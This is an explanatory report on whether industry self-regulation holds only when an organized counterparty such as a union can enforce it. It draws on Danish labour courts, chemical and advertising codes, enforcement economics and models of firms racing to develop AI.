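# Does industry self-regulation hold only when an organized counterparty can enforce it?

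## What counts as self-regulation, and what is a counterparty?

In industry self-regulation, companies rather than the state make the rules for their own trade and take at least some part in enforcing them. Examples include advertising pledges, chemical safety codes, timber labels and wage agreements with unions. McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019) observe in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a review for the British government, that governments find self-regulation attractive because it can work faster than legislation and costs them less. The schemes differ enormously in what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

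When a Danish employer breaks a collective agreement, the trade union that signed it can take the employer to a special Labour Court. In December 2017 that court imposed a penalty of 14 million kroner, about €1.9 million, on an Italian company, according to Boesen and Pedersen's *A fine of DKK 14 million has been imposed*. By contrast, an American chemical company in the 1990s had to accept its trade association's code, Responsible Care, as a condition of membership, but it graded its own progress once a year. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

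### Unilateral codes and bargained agreements

McEntaggart and colleagues point out that scholars and officials use the word "self-regulation" inconsistently. King and Lenox reserve it for standards that a trade association sponsors. That suits a study of the chemical industry, but it would exclude the Danish employer and every scheme in which an outside party has a say. A wider definition is more useful for comparing the two: industry rules that private parties, not the state, make and at least partly enforce. The Danish agreement qualifies even though the court is public, because unions and employers write the rules and decide whether to complain.

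Within that wide class, the important distinction is who can change the rules. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998) separates "unilateral commitments", where firms set both the targets and the compliance provisions themselves, from "negotiated agreements", which are contracts between industry and public authorities. The second category is too narrow for labor relations or clothing, where the other side is a union, so "bargained agreement" is a better term. A bargained agreement is a set of rules that firms settle with another organized party and that neither side may change alone while it is in force. A unilateral code is a set of promises that a firm or trade body writes itself and can change without anyone else's consent.

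CO-industri's Danish *Collective Agreement for Salaried Employees in Industry* (2023) forbids the signatories and their members from trying "openly or secretly" to enforce any change in it while it is in force. No unilateral code contains a clause like that, because a firm has nobody to make that promise to. If a company invites campaigners to comment on a draft and accepts all their suggestions, the result is still a unilateral code if the company can rewrite it the following year.

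### Four tests of a counterparty

A counterparty is an organized party outside the firm and its trade body that has a stake in the firm's promise and can impose a sanction when the firm breaks it. The sanction may be a fine, a strike, a boycott, expulsion from a scheme or a lost contract. Some counterparties also have standing, meaning a recognized right to bring a complaint before a court, an arbitrator or a panel. Standing helps a great deal, but a union that can strike or a retailer that can cancel an order can impose sanctions without it.

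Four tests pick out a counterparty from the many groups that take an interest in an industry's behavior.

1. It has a stake in the promise, so that it loses something when the firm breaks it. A union's members lose pay. Under the Danish Labour Court's *The Labour Court and Industrial Arbitration Act* (2008), moreover, the penalty goes to the complainant and not to the treasury.
2. It can see a breach. Employees know what is on their payslips, whereas the neighbors of a factory may have no idea what is in the river.
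3. It can impose a cost that the firm would rather avoid.
4. It is organized enough to decide and act. The Danish Labour Court applies this test literally: an individual employee cannot bring a case there, and the union must do it.

Shoppers show why the last test matters. They have a stake in whether a shirt comes from a safe factory, they sometimes learn of breaches from journalists, and the brand would suffer if they all stopped buying. But nobody decides on their behalf when to stop buying and when to resume, so the brand has no one to bargain with. A consumer federation could fill that role.

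All four tests are matters of degree, and a party may not need a constant presence to pass them. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1991), which argues for giving public interest groups a formal place in regulation, describes how the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations worked in the early 1980s. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the national standards body's committees at a time. For the rest, it trusted the standards body to warn it when consumers' interests were at stake. This trust was realistic because the federation would probably find out later anyway and could then cause political trouble.

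### Regulators, competitors, auditors and partners

Several other groups can be mistaken for counterparties. One is a regulator, a public body that applies the law to every firm in its field, whether or not the firm has promised anything. It may punish the same conduct that a code forbids, but it does so because the conduct is illegal. If the industry dropped the code, the regulator would keep its powers.

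Competitors don't qualify as a counterparty, although they often have the strongest stake in enforcement, since a firm that pays to comply is at a disadvantage to one that cheats. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules (the laws against collusion between competitors) often limit how far firms may penalize one another under a collective agreement. Competitors also belong to the trade body that wrote the code, so they can relax it together if it becomes a burden to all of them.

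A paid auditor may see more than anyone else outside the firm, but it has no stake in the promise beyond its fee and cannot impose a sanction of its own. The scope of its work also depends on the client. When the American chemical industry introduced outside verification in 1994, the trade association hired a private consultant to run all the checks. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, the verifiers confirmed, for example, that a company had a documented plan for transport accidents, but did not evaluate whether the plan would work.

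A counterparty is most easily confused with a partner, an outside group that advises on or endorses a scheme but cannot punish a breach. The same trade association had a Public Advisory Panel, and a member who served for seven years recounts in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that the panel ended in 2000 and its successor in 2006. A party whose seat depends on the industry's goodwill cannot threaten the industry. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a well-known charity that could drive away a company's customers by resigning publicly is already partly a counterparty.

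### When the government is the other side

A government can be a counterparty, a lawmaker, or both toward the same firm. It is a counterparty when a particular firm has made it a promise and it can act against the firm for breaking that promise. As a lawmaker, it binds everyone, including firms that promised nothing.

The Dutch environmental "covenants" of the 1990s, which Börkey and Lévêque describe, gave the government contracts it could enforce. The state and an industry association first signed a non-binding declaration of intent. Individual firms then signed contracts with the government under that declaration, and those contracts could make a firm liable in a civil court. German constitutional law did not allow the government to sign such agreements. When German industry associations pledged in the mid-1990s to cut greenhouse gas emissions, the federal government announced that it would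 hold back two planned ordinances, one on waste heat and one on energy audits. It had no contract to enforce, but it had the threat of law, meaning the prospect that the state will legislate or prosecute if private rules fail.

A counterparty's sanction falls on the firm that broke its promise, while new legislation falls on the whole industry, including the firms that behaved well, so each firm can hope that the others will do enough to prevent it. A Danish scheme of the same period combined both kinds of pressure. Denmark taxed industrial carbon dioxide emissions and gave certain energy-intensive firms a lower rate if they committed themselves to energy-saving investments. A firm that broke its commitment became liable for the full tax and had to repay the reduction it had received. Parliament imposed the tax through legislation, but the state then enforced each firm's commitment much as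 a creditor would.

### Three ways for a code to hold

People who disagree about whether self-regulation "works" often mean different things by the word. A code can hold in the sense of compliance, where firms do what it says, or durability, where it survives when it becomes costly. It can also be stringent, meaning that it demands something costly.

American food companies have been rated compliant with their voluntary advertising code while many children still see branded content for unhealthy food. The Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative began in 2006 with ten leading companies, each of which at first wrote its own nutrition criteria, according to Healthy Eating Research's *Assessing the Public Health Impacts* (2021). Uniform criteria followed in 2011. BBB National Programs' *Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI)* sets out the companies' promise that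 advertising "primarily directed to" children under 13 will feature only foods that meet the criteria, or no food at all. BBB National Programs' *CFBAI and CCAI Publish the 2024 Annual Report on Participant Compliance* rates compliance as excellent for all 21 participants, though the rating comes from the scheme's own administrator. Yet in the summer of 2025 researchers reported that two-thirds of children saw branded content for candy, fast food and other unhealthy products on YouTube, according to FoodNavigator's *Food companies further limit advertising to children across digital media* (2026).

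Both can be true, because a child can see a candy brand in a video that the pledge does not cover. The companies comply with the code, but its rules look weak. Firms can also tighten a unilateral code whenever they like, as these companies did in January 2026 when they extended theirs to streaming platforms, podcasts and other digital media.

This is an old problem in the study of treaties. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) responds to scholars who had noticed that states mostly obey their treaties with very little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. The paper argues that states may comply because the treaties require little of them. It gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own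 district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

States choose their treaties and firms choose their codes, so both can choose commitments that require little change. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The equivalent for an industry code is stringency. Stringency is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a firm would have done without the code, but without some estimate of it, a high compliance rate is little evidence that the code changed the firm's behavior.

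If a code has never placed much of a burden on its members, its durability is untested, however old it is. A unilateral code can also keep its name while its commitments weaken, so judging its durability requires tracking those commitments over time.

### Necessary, or sufficient?

The report's question is, strictly, whether self-regulation needs an organized counterparty that can enforce it, that is, whether codes fail without one. Anyone who hopes to rescue a weak code by finding it a counterparty must also assume that a counterparty is enough to make a code hold. Either claim could be true without the other.

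Andrew King supports part of the claim that self-regulation needs a counterparty to enforce it. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he puts a direct means of punishing firms first among the conditions for an effective scheme. King and Lenox also describe the arguments of other scholars, who think that embarrassment among peers, shared norms and the exchange of good practice can do much to make a scheme effective. Even if King is right that a scheme needs sanctions, it may not need an organized counterparty, because a trade body could punish its own members by expelling them.

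Evidence that self-regulation can hold without a counterparty would be a code that demanded a sacrifice from firms, that they obeyed, and that lasted through a period when it hurt them, with nobody outside the industry who passed the four tests. The tests rule out saving the claim by calling public opinion or a nervous legislature a counterparty after the fact. A code kept alive by the threat of law would still count against the need for a counterparty, although it would support the more modest view that firms need some kind of outside pressure.

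An agreement that failed even though its counterparty passed all four tests would be evidence against sufficiency. Firms might have broken it despite the penalty, or refused to renew it once it began to cost them money. The counterparty might also have accepted terms so easy that complying with them changed nothing.

Neither claim is easy to test by comparing the two kinds of scheme, for the reason Downs and colleagues give. A firm that faces a strong union may agree only to what it was going to do anyway, while a firm that faces nobody can promise a great deal because no one will hold it to its promises. Bargained agreements may also arise mainly in industries where breaches are easy to see, which would make them look more effective than they are. Clothing and forestry are especially useful cases because both kinds of scheme have operated there side by side. The table sorts the main cases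 by who wrote the rules and who, on paper, can punish a breach.

| Case | Who wrote the rules | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Danish collective agreements | Unions and employers together | Either side, through the Labour Court |
| Clothing: the binding factory-safety accord for Bangladesh | Brands and international unions | The unions, through arbitration |
| Clothing: brands' own supplier codes | Each brand | The brand, against its suppliers |
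| Forestry: Forest Stewardship Council | Environmental groups, social groups and timber businesses | Certifiers, who can withdraw the label |
| Forestry: Sustainable Forestry Initiative, at its start | The American forest and paper trade association | The trade association |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care | The chemical trade association | The trade association, by expulsion |
| Finance | Exchanges, banks and their associations | The body that wrote the rules, sometimes with a state regulator behind it |
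| Technology before the AI pledges | Companies and industry groups | Mostly the companies themselves |
| American nuclear power | The operators' own institute | The institute, which can pass its assessments to the state regulator |
| Frontier safety frameworks (AI companies' published policies on testing their most capable models and on what they will do if these prove dangerous) | Each company | In dispute: candidates include governments, staff, customers, insurers and campaigners |

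## Why would a firm keep a promise that costs it money?

A firm that breaks a promise usually saves money straight away, while the punishment comes later, if at all. If the firm cares only about profit and weighs a risk by its average cost, it keeps the promise when

chance of detection × sanction > money saved by the breach.

Suppose a factory has promised to treat its waste but could save $20 million by dumping it. If the chance that anyone finds out is 25% and the fine is $40 million, the expected fine is $10 million, and the firm breaks its promise. If an on-site body, such as a safety committee with access to the treatment plant, raises that chance to 80%, the expected fine rises to $32 million and the firm keeps its promise. Without the committee, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to have the same effect.

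The "chance of detection" has to be the chance that a breach leads to payment of the sanction. If the committee notices 80% of breaches but complains about only half of them, that chance is 40%, the expected sanction is $16 million, and dumping is profitable again.

Some managers don't calculate like this. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) point out in *Responsive Regulation* that some companies refuse to fix prices whatever the refusal costs them. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, expects such sacrifices to be rare because shareholders can replace a manager who gives up profit for the public good, though he allows that closely held private firms may be different. Either way, an industry-wide code can't rely on every firm having scrupulous managers.

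### What a good name is worth

Even if nobody can fine a firm for breaking a promise, it may keep the promise to avoid losing customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough by itself. They assumed that no court or other outsider enforces contracts, and that buyers cannot judge a product's quality until they have bought it. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops trusting it.

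A firm that earns only the normal competitive return will cheat, because it has no extra profit to lose. It stays honest only if its prices bring in a continuing extra profit whose present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. Money the firm has spent on its brand and could not recover by closing down has a similar effect.

The present value depends on the firm's discount factor, which is what a dollar next year is worth to it today. Suppose a good reputation brings in $5 million a year, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth 5 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or $45 million. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth only $5 million. If breaking the promise saves $20 million, only a firm with a discount factor above 0.8 is patient enough to keep it.

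A firm can have a low discount factor without being greedy or badly managed. The political scientist John Scholz, whose work Ayres and Braithwaite build on, multiplies the ordinary discount factor for future money by the perceived chance that there will be another round. A firm might discount next year's money by only 5% but see an even chance that a rival will have captured the market by then. Its discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and its reputation is worth less than $5 million. A firm racing to capture a market can therefore break a promise for a sum that would not tempt it in a settled market.

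Reputation also works best when the customer is the one who suffers from the breach. Someone who buys a bad appliance finds out and goes elsewhere, but someone who buys a solvent is not harmed when the plant pollutes a nearby river. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated an earlier study of how companies fare after news of an environmental violation. Share prices fell, but on average there was no significant reputational penalty, meaning a loss beyond what legal costs would explain. This was true both in the 1980s and 1990s and in more recent data. Customers may therefore be weaker enforcers of promises that protect third parties than the third parties themselves would be.

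### Ten thousand victims

Suppose the factory's waste costs each of 10,000 people downstream $3,000. Their total loss is $30 million, and a lawsuit would cost $500,000, which they could cover by putting in $50 each. But no one alone will spend $500,000 to recover $3,000, and each person can reason that her own $50 will not decide whether the case goes ahead, and that she will benefit anyway if the others pay. A single fishing company that had lost the whole $30 million would sue.

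*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gave the standard account of this problem. Members of a large group won't act on a common interest unless each has an individual reason to join in or someone compels them. A lawyer who takes the victims' case for a share of the winnings can sometimes supply that reason. When nobody does, the victims are among those who, in Olson's words, "suffer in silence".

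A trade union is already organized to enforce a promise before a firm breaks it. It has dues, staff and lawyers, and it can spread their cost over many complaints. Firms in an industry can also organize more easily than their victims, since they are often few and each has a lot at stake. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on the political scientist Murray Edelman's related idea that scattered publics tend to win symbolic rewards, while concentrated interests win tangible ones. For example, campaigners may celebrate a new law and learn ten years later that nobody has ever enforced it.

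A breach can be detected without being punished. If all 10,000 people see the dead fish but cannot act together, the sanction in the inequality is zero.

### Why firms find it hard to police one another

Firms in the same industry face a version of Olson's problem. Outsiders often cannot tell a clean plant from a dirty one, so, as Lenox explains, the firms share a reputation. Suppose an industry has 20 firms, and $10 million spent on safety by any one of them raises the value of the industry's reputation by $30 million, spread evenly across the firms. Each firm gains only $1.5 million from its own $10 million, so it has no reason to spend the money and would do better to free ride by letting the other 19 pay. If all 20 spent the money, each would be $20 million better off.

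A code that gives its members a badge gives each firm a private reason to join. It also causes adverse selection, meaning that it attracts the firms that are worst for the scheme. A company with a poor safety record gains the most from looking respectable, and it may be able to cite its membership in court as evidence of care. Lenox reports that the firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be the dirtier ones. Once a firm has joined, moral hazard sets in, because a firm that the badge protects from blame has less reason to spend money on avoiding accidents. Even a firm that joined in good faith may let its standards slip.

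Sanctions would help with both problems, and some communities impose them on their members. In some New England harbors, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of a neighbor who overfishes. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracized merchants who broke their commercial code. But a modern trade association can't destroy a member's property, and antitrust law limits its use of fines and collective boycotts. Lenox adds that a firm can escape any punishment by leaving the scheme.

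That limits what the association can do. If membership is worth $15 million to a firm and a breach saves it $20 million, the threat of expulsion will not deter it, even if it is certain to be caught. Some firms may still bear the cost of a scheme for the others when they fear that its collapse would bring legislation.

### Changing the promise instead of breaking it

The inequality applies only if there is a breach to detect, and a company that writes its own code can avoid a breach by amending it. In the example of the factory with the safety committee, dumping would save $20 million but bring an expected sanction of $32 million. If the promise to treat waste is in the company's own code, the company can amend the code to ask for "appropriate" treatment and shut the treatment plant the next day. The committee will then have no breach to report. The only remaining sanction is the public's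 reaction to the change, and the company gains if that costs it less than $20 million. Openly announcing a new policy will probably cost it less than being caught cheating.

To drop a promise made in a bargained agreement, a company needs the counterparty's consent, which it may have to buy. If dropping the promise would save the company $20 million but the promise is worth $30 million to the counterparty, the company cannot offer enough, and the promise stands. If the promise is worth only $12 million to the counterparty, the two sides can settle on a price between $12 million and $20 million. The company can then drop the promise, but the people it protected receive something in return.

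The need for the counterparty's consent protects the promise only while the agreement runs. The company can refuse to renew the agreement when it expires, and a weak or badly informed counterparty may agree to a change for too little in return. Companies can also add safeguards to their own codes, such as a notice period or a review by an outside panel. These make amendments slower and more visible, but the company can amend the safeguards too unless someone else can enforce them.

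### Giving outsiders the right to complain

If victims are often too scattered to act and trade bodies too weak, the obvious alternative is a public inspector. Scholz describes a factory that must cut its sulfur emissions. If the inspector is flexible and the management cooperates, the factory develops its own technique and removes 100 tons a year for $2 million. If the inspector insists on every rule and the firm does the bare minimum, it removes 75 tons for $3 million. Both sides do better by cooperating, but the firm does better still if it cheats while the inspector is lenient, because it then removes 50 tons and pays only $1 million.

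Scholz proposes that the inspector cooperate until the firm cheats, punish it, and forgive it when it complies again. This requires the two sides to meet repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite saw that repeated contact also lets a firm win the inspector over, which they call capture. Agencies commonly rotate inspectors to guard against capture, but that destroys the familiarity on which cooperation depends.

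In one model of capture, the agency gives some weight to the firm's interests as well as the public's. Suppose, for example, that cheating under a lenient inspector is worth 4 to the firm and 1 to the public, while cheating under a strict one is worth 2 to each. An inspector who gives more than a third of the weight to the firm's interests, and the rest to the public's, will not punish cheating.

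Their remedy, tripartism, is to bring in a public interest group, such as an environmental organization or a trade union. The group sees everything that the regulator sees, has a seat when the regulator and the firm negotiate, and can take the firm to court on the same terms as the regulator. In a unionized workplace, elected safety representatives would accompany the inspector, receive a copy of the report, and bring the case themselves if the inspector dropped it. Most Australian states had recently moved toward such a system.

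Giving groups standing to sue makes capture more expensive. If $1 million of lobbying is enough to soften the agency and cheating brings the firm $5 million, capture is profitable. If five groups also have standing and each costs as much to win over as the agency, the firm must spend $6 million, more than it gains by cheating, because any group it doesn't win over can still sue. Some activists will refuse any amount. Ayres and Braithwaite expect few cases to reach a judge, but they think a group's views will carry weight in negotiations only if it could go to court.

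One objection is that the groups need oversight too. Firms can capture them, or their leaders may use their position to start a political career. Some groups may also prefer a fight to a settlement, because conflict brings in members and donations, and may harass a firm that is complying. Scholz found some evidence for this worry when he compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states. Enforcement was less effective where labor was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that poor enforcement may have caused the workers' involvement. The study also measured involvement by counting complaints, which is very different from taking part in negotiations.

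They answer the concern about capture by arguing that the position of guardian should be open to challenge. If information about regulatory deals is public, rival leaders and groups can expose a guardian that has sold out and take its place. They also argue that exclusion causes much zealotry. In their model, a group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying does best to attack every time, whereas a group with full information can attack only those that cheat. They cite the Australian and Swedish union confederations as powerful bodies that rarely trade real gains for symbolic ones.

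The reply about zealotry is persuasive within its limits. The argument that rival groups will keep each other honest is weaker, because somebody has to bear the cost of founding the rival, which is Olson's problem again. Ayres and Braithwaite assume that most business regulations will have a suitable group behind them, since somebody must have campaigned for the law. A voluntary code may never have had such a campaign. They also designed tripartism for enforcing laws, so applying it to private codes extends their argument. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that they underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

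*Tripartism*, the journal version, describes its case as purely theoretical and invites others to find out where it holds. Mascini (2013) argues in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that later writers largely reduced the book to a different idea, the ladder of escalating penalties from which a regulator can choose.

### Promises between racing firms

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the short race, where reputation is weakest. Two firms compete to finish an AI product. In each round a firm either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The winner takes a large prize, but a winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

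With these speeds, both firms are better off rushing if constant rushing carries less than about a 33% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 78%, self-interest makes each firm careful. In between, they would do better if both were careful, but each is tempted to rush.

The firms can pledge to each other to take precautions, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. A firm that declines may rush without punishment, but a rival that wanted a pledge will then rush too, so refusing doesn't let a firm get ahead of a careful rival. If a firm pledges and then rushes, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. The simulation follows a population of 100 players who tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

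Pledges backed by sanctions made rushing much rarer in the middle range of risk, but only if the sanction slowed the cheat more than the punisher. When a firm could slow a cheating rival by a full unit of speed and lose only 0.3 itself, the pledges worked well. When both lost the same amount, some firms pledged and then cheated. Han and colleagues also tried punishing all rushing, whether or not a firm had pledged. This suppressed rushing even where the risk was low and both firms gained from it.

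This last result needs careful interpretation because a disaster in the model harms only the firm that took the risk. Outsiders might object to a low-risk race that suits both firms. The model also makes enforcement easier than it is in practice, since the punisher knows whether the other firm took precautions and nobody can rewrite a pledge halfway through the race. Most importantly, either a competitor or an outside institution can do the punishing, so the model supports the need for sanctions but doesn't show that an organized counterparty must impose them.

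*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that make no pledges. Each chooses how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both face a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when the danger is low, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up when the danger is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is easier when the firms are patient and harder when they can hide their latest systems until release, because a firm can then build a long lead before its rival responds. This kind of restraint also depends on the danger reaching the firms' own profits.

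People may not respond to risk as neatly as either model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a similar race in pairs. Rushing moved a player 1.5 steps instead of one and raised the chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum that varied between groups. Players whose maximum was 90% rushed about as often as those whose maximum was 60%, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict players' choices.

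The setback happened by chance and was not a punishment by someone else, so the experiment does not directly test the inequality. It does suggest that a larger penalty may change behavior less than the arithmetic implies. Players who were behind tended to rush more, though the link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Players were also substantially more likely to rush just after their opponent had done so. This finding was more robust, though it came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance.

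## How do Danish unions and employers enforce their own rules?

Denmark has no labor code and no statutory minimum wage. Unions and employers' organizations settle pay, working hours and the right to strike between themselves, according to Eurofound's *Working life country profile for Denmark*. Each side can penalize the other for breaking the rules, and both have done so for more than a century. Denmark is therefore a good case for studying what a bargained agreement can achieve when the counterparty is strong.

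### The lockout of 1899

Danish employers and unions each formed a national confederation in the late 1890s. The unions had learned to pool their strength and strike against one employer at a time. In 1899 the employers tried to end this tactic with a lockout, shutting out their own workers and stopping their pay. Arthurs (1963), in *Labour Lore and Labour Law*, estimates that the lockout involved about a fifth of the workforce outside farming and that about 3 million working days were lost. In 1998, a far larger workforce lost 3.2 million days. That was the worst year since the current statistics began in 1996, according to Danmarks Statistik's official count of work stoppages, *Arbejdsstandsninger 2025* (2026).

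In the settlement known as the September Compromise, the employers accepted national unions as legitimate bargaining partners, and in return the unions accepted the employers' right to manage the workplace (Knudsen, Lind and Refslund, *Denmark*, 2023).

*Konflikthåndtering i det fagretlige system*, a union handbook on handling disputes (Leidersdorff-Ernst and Jørgensen 2016), traces the present system for enforcing agreements between Danish unions and employers to a committee set up in 1908. Disputes about the terms of a new agreement go to an official conciliator, disputes about what an existing agreement means go to arbitration, and alleged breaches go to the Labour Court. This structure has changed little since.

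While an agreement is in force, a peace obligation bars both sides from strikes and lockouts over the matters the agreement covers. Workers may still stop work if the employer fails to pay them, if continuing would put them in serious danger, or if someone violates their personal integrity. Both sides may take industrial action again when the agreement comes up for renewal.

The current agreement still binds a company that quits its employers' association. If the agreement lapses, its terms still apply until the parties sign a new one or a stoppage begins. Lenox's worry that a firm can escape a trade association's punishment by leaving the scheme therefore applies much less in Denmark.

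Employers have also disciplined one another. Arthurs found that in the early 1960s the employers' confederation could order its members to join a lockout. A member that disobeyed, or that took over work from a company in dispute, risked a fine and ultimately expulsion. The confederation also collected 0.25% of each member's payroll for a fund that supported companies during stoppages. Few trade associations have sanctions like these, and the need to stand up to the unions probably helps explain why Danish employers accepted them. Arthurs also points to a guild tradition, the small size of many firms and a limited home market.

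### From the shop floor to the Labour Court

If a packaging company stops paying a supplement for night shifts, the shop steward, an employee who represents the union's members at the workplace, raises it with the manager. Leidersdorff-Ernst and Jørgensen report that the great majority of disputes end at this local stage.

If the dispute remains unsettled, the union asks for a conciliation meeting. Each organization normally appoints one conciliator, and they often meet on the company's premises. The conciliators need not be impartial, but they may not have a personal interest in the matter. If they agree, they can settle the dispute even against the wishes of the company and the workers involved, according to the Danish Labour Court. If they can't settle it, the national organizations may hold a further meeting. A company that refuses to take part, or delays the process, risks a penalty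 for that alone.

If the company argues that the supplement doesn't apply to its new shift pattern, the dispute is about interpretation and goes to arbitration. Each side appoints two members of the tribunal, and the president of the Labour Court appoints an umpire, usually a judge. In September 2025 a branch of 3F, a large general union, asked for such a tribunal, a faglig voldgiftsret, to decide whether the builder Per Aarsleff had broken the rules on working time. The umpire, a former president of the Supreme Court, sat with two union officials and two employer representatives. In most cases the umpire gives an opinion straight after the hearing, and the parties can then settle on those terms without a formal award.

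If the company has no such argument and hasn't paid, the dispute is about a breach. The union confederation calls a joint meeting with the employers' confederation, normally within 14 days. Negotiators from the two confederations, who had no part in the quarrel, discuss the case while the company and the workers wait outside. In the first half of 2009, about 64% of these cases ended in a full or partial settlement, a withdrawal or an agreement on how to proceed. The union can take the rest to the Labour Court.

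Companies have some room to delay because breaches and disagreements about interpretation go to different forums. According to Leidersdorff-Ernst and Jørgensen, employers often argue that an alleged breach is a disagreement about interpretation, and a union that starts in the wrong forum can lose up to a year.

At a full hearing of the Labour Court, three judges nominated by the employers' side and three by the employees' side sit with a presiding judge, normally from the Supreme Court. The nominated judges include union leaders and directors of employers' organizations. The presiding judge votes last and so breaks any tie. The court doesn't publish dissenting opinions, and nobody can appeal its judgments to a higher court. A company that belongs to none of the nominating organizations can ask for a hearing without the nominated judges.

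Individual workers can't bring cases in the Labour Court because the agreement belongs to the union that signed it. They depend on the union to decide which cases are worth pursuing. If the union won't act, a worker can still sue for unpaid wages in the ordinary courts. A company outside any employers' association, by contrast, can sue and be sued in the Labour Court in its own name.

### What a breach costs

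The Labour Court (Arbejdsretten) received 920 cases in 2025, according to its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025*. The main union confederation brought 901 of them and the main employers' confederation brought five. Of the 851 cases the court closed that year, 449 lapsed, mostly because the parties settled or the complainant withdrew, and 307 ended in a default judgment. Only nine reached a judgment after a full hearing, and those took an average of 418 days.

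Of the cases the court received, 775 were against employers outside the main employers' confederation, many of them over low pay or missing pension contributions. The confederation's members may comply better, or their associations may settle disputes before they reach the court; the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of the court's work concerns companies without a strong association behind them, some of which deny that an agreement binds them.

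In 2017, the Italian builder Solesi, which had workers temporarily in Denmark, had to pay the union 3F 14 million kroner. The court rejected Solesi's argument that part of the agreement it had signed with 3F was invalid under European Union law. It set the penalty at the amount Solesi had saved plus a punitive addition, and awarded all of it to the union, including the part that related to workers who were not members. According to Boesen and Pedersen, the court reasoned that without this rule, the system might fail to prevent "social dumping", the undercutting of local pay with cheaper foreign labor.

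The punitive addition matters because some breaches are never discovered. If a company has an 80% chance of being caught and made to pay, the addition must exceed a quarter of what it saved for underpayment to lose money on average. Foreign workers who don't know the agreement may never complain, which lowers that chance.

Winning a case can also persuade foreign workers to join a union. Knudsen and colleagues describe a group of Italian companies, hostile to unions, that built a new Copenhagen metro line from 2011. The unions won a case against the group in the Labour Court and distributed the fine among the workers. About 30% of the foreign workers on the project joined a union, compared with 6 to 7% of other foreign workers in Copenhagen.

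Workers also pay a penalty if they break the peace obligation. The Labour Court follows the current rates, which the two confederations agreed in 2018: 50 kroner an hour for an unskilled worker and 56 kroner (about €7.50) for a skilled one. In May 2025, the court applied the higher rate to a group of carpenters who had stopped work for about two weeks because they thought their scaffold was unsafe (Arbejdsretten, 2025).

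The carpenters had stopped work over the safety of a scaffold. A worker from another company had fallen on it, and the state safety inspectorate had ordered immediate repairs, warning that a collapse could kill. But the inspectorate never closed the scaffold, and other workers kept using it. The court held that such a stoppage is normally lawful only if the inspectorate has banned use of the scaffold, and that repair orders and workers' own fears are not enough. The carpenters had to pay the employers' confederation a fine totaling 23,100 kroner for 412.5 hours, and they received no wages for the stoppage.

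The fine was small, but the judgment shows how much the peace obligation can require of workers. It also shows that employers would lose a cheap legal remedy against sudden strikes if the system collapsed. The union has to help enforce the obligation against its own members, and it may have to pay a penalty if it fails to order them back to work during an unlawful strike. The largest penalty the Danish Labour Court lists against an organization is 20 million kroner.

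Employers reported 638 unlawful stoppages to the union confederation in 2007 and 112 in 2015. The court received five cases about such stoppages in 2025. Penalties probably don't fully explain the decline, because they existed throughout. Knudsen and colleagues point to stricter procedures that manufacturing unions and employers agreed in 2004, and to lower inflation, which removed a common reason for walking out.

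### Making a company sign

The Labour Court can penalize a company for breaking a collective agreement. No Danish law forces a company to sign one, so unions have to impose financial losses on companies that refuse.

When McDonald's came to Denmark, it refused to accept a union agreement, unlike its competitor Burger King. Petersen's *Boycott McDonald's campaign* describes how a group of young trade unionists and the national apprentices' organization began a campaign against the company in 1982. They had little success. The press sided with McDonald's at first, and the company got some employees to write to the apprentices' organization asking it to stop.

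In the autumn of 1988 the hotel and restaurant workers' unions began a much larger action, together with youth organizations and the rest of the union movement. A union magazine published a blockade notice that October. Activists demonstrated outside restaurants in Copenhagen and the provinces, and newspapers that had backed the company changed sides. Just before Whitsun in 1989 McDonald's joined the hotel and restaurant employers' association, which bound it to the agreement. Its employees received an immediate pay rise, and the union gained the right to negotiate for them.

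McDonald's had resisted the same demand for more than six years and gave way within a year of the joint action. It may have done so because it now faced an organized opponent that could disrupt its business, but the press also turned against it during the same months, and it's hard to say how much of the pressure came from each. The earlier campaign may also have helped.

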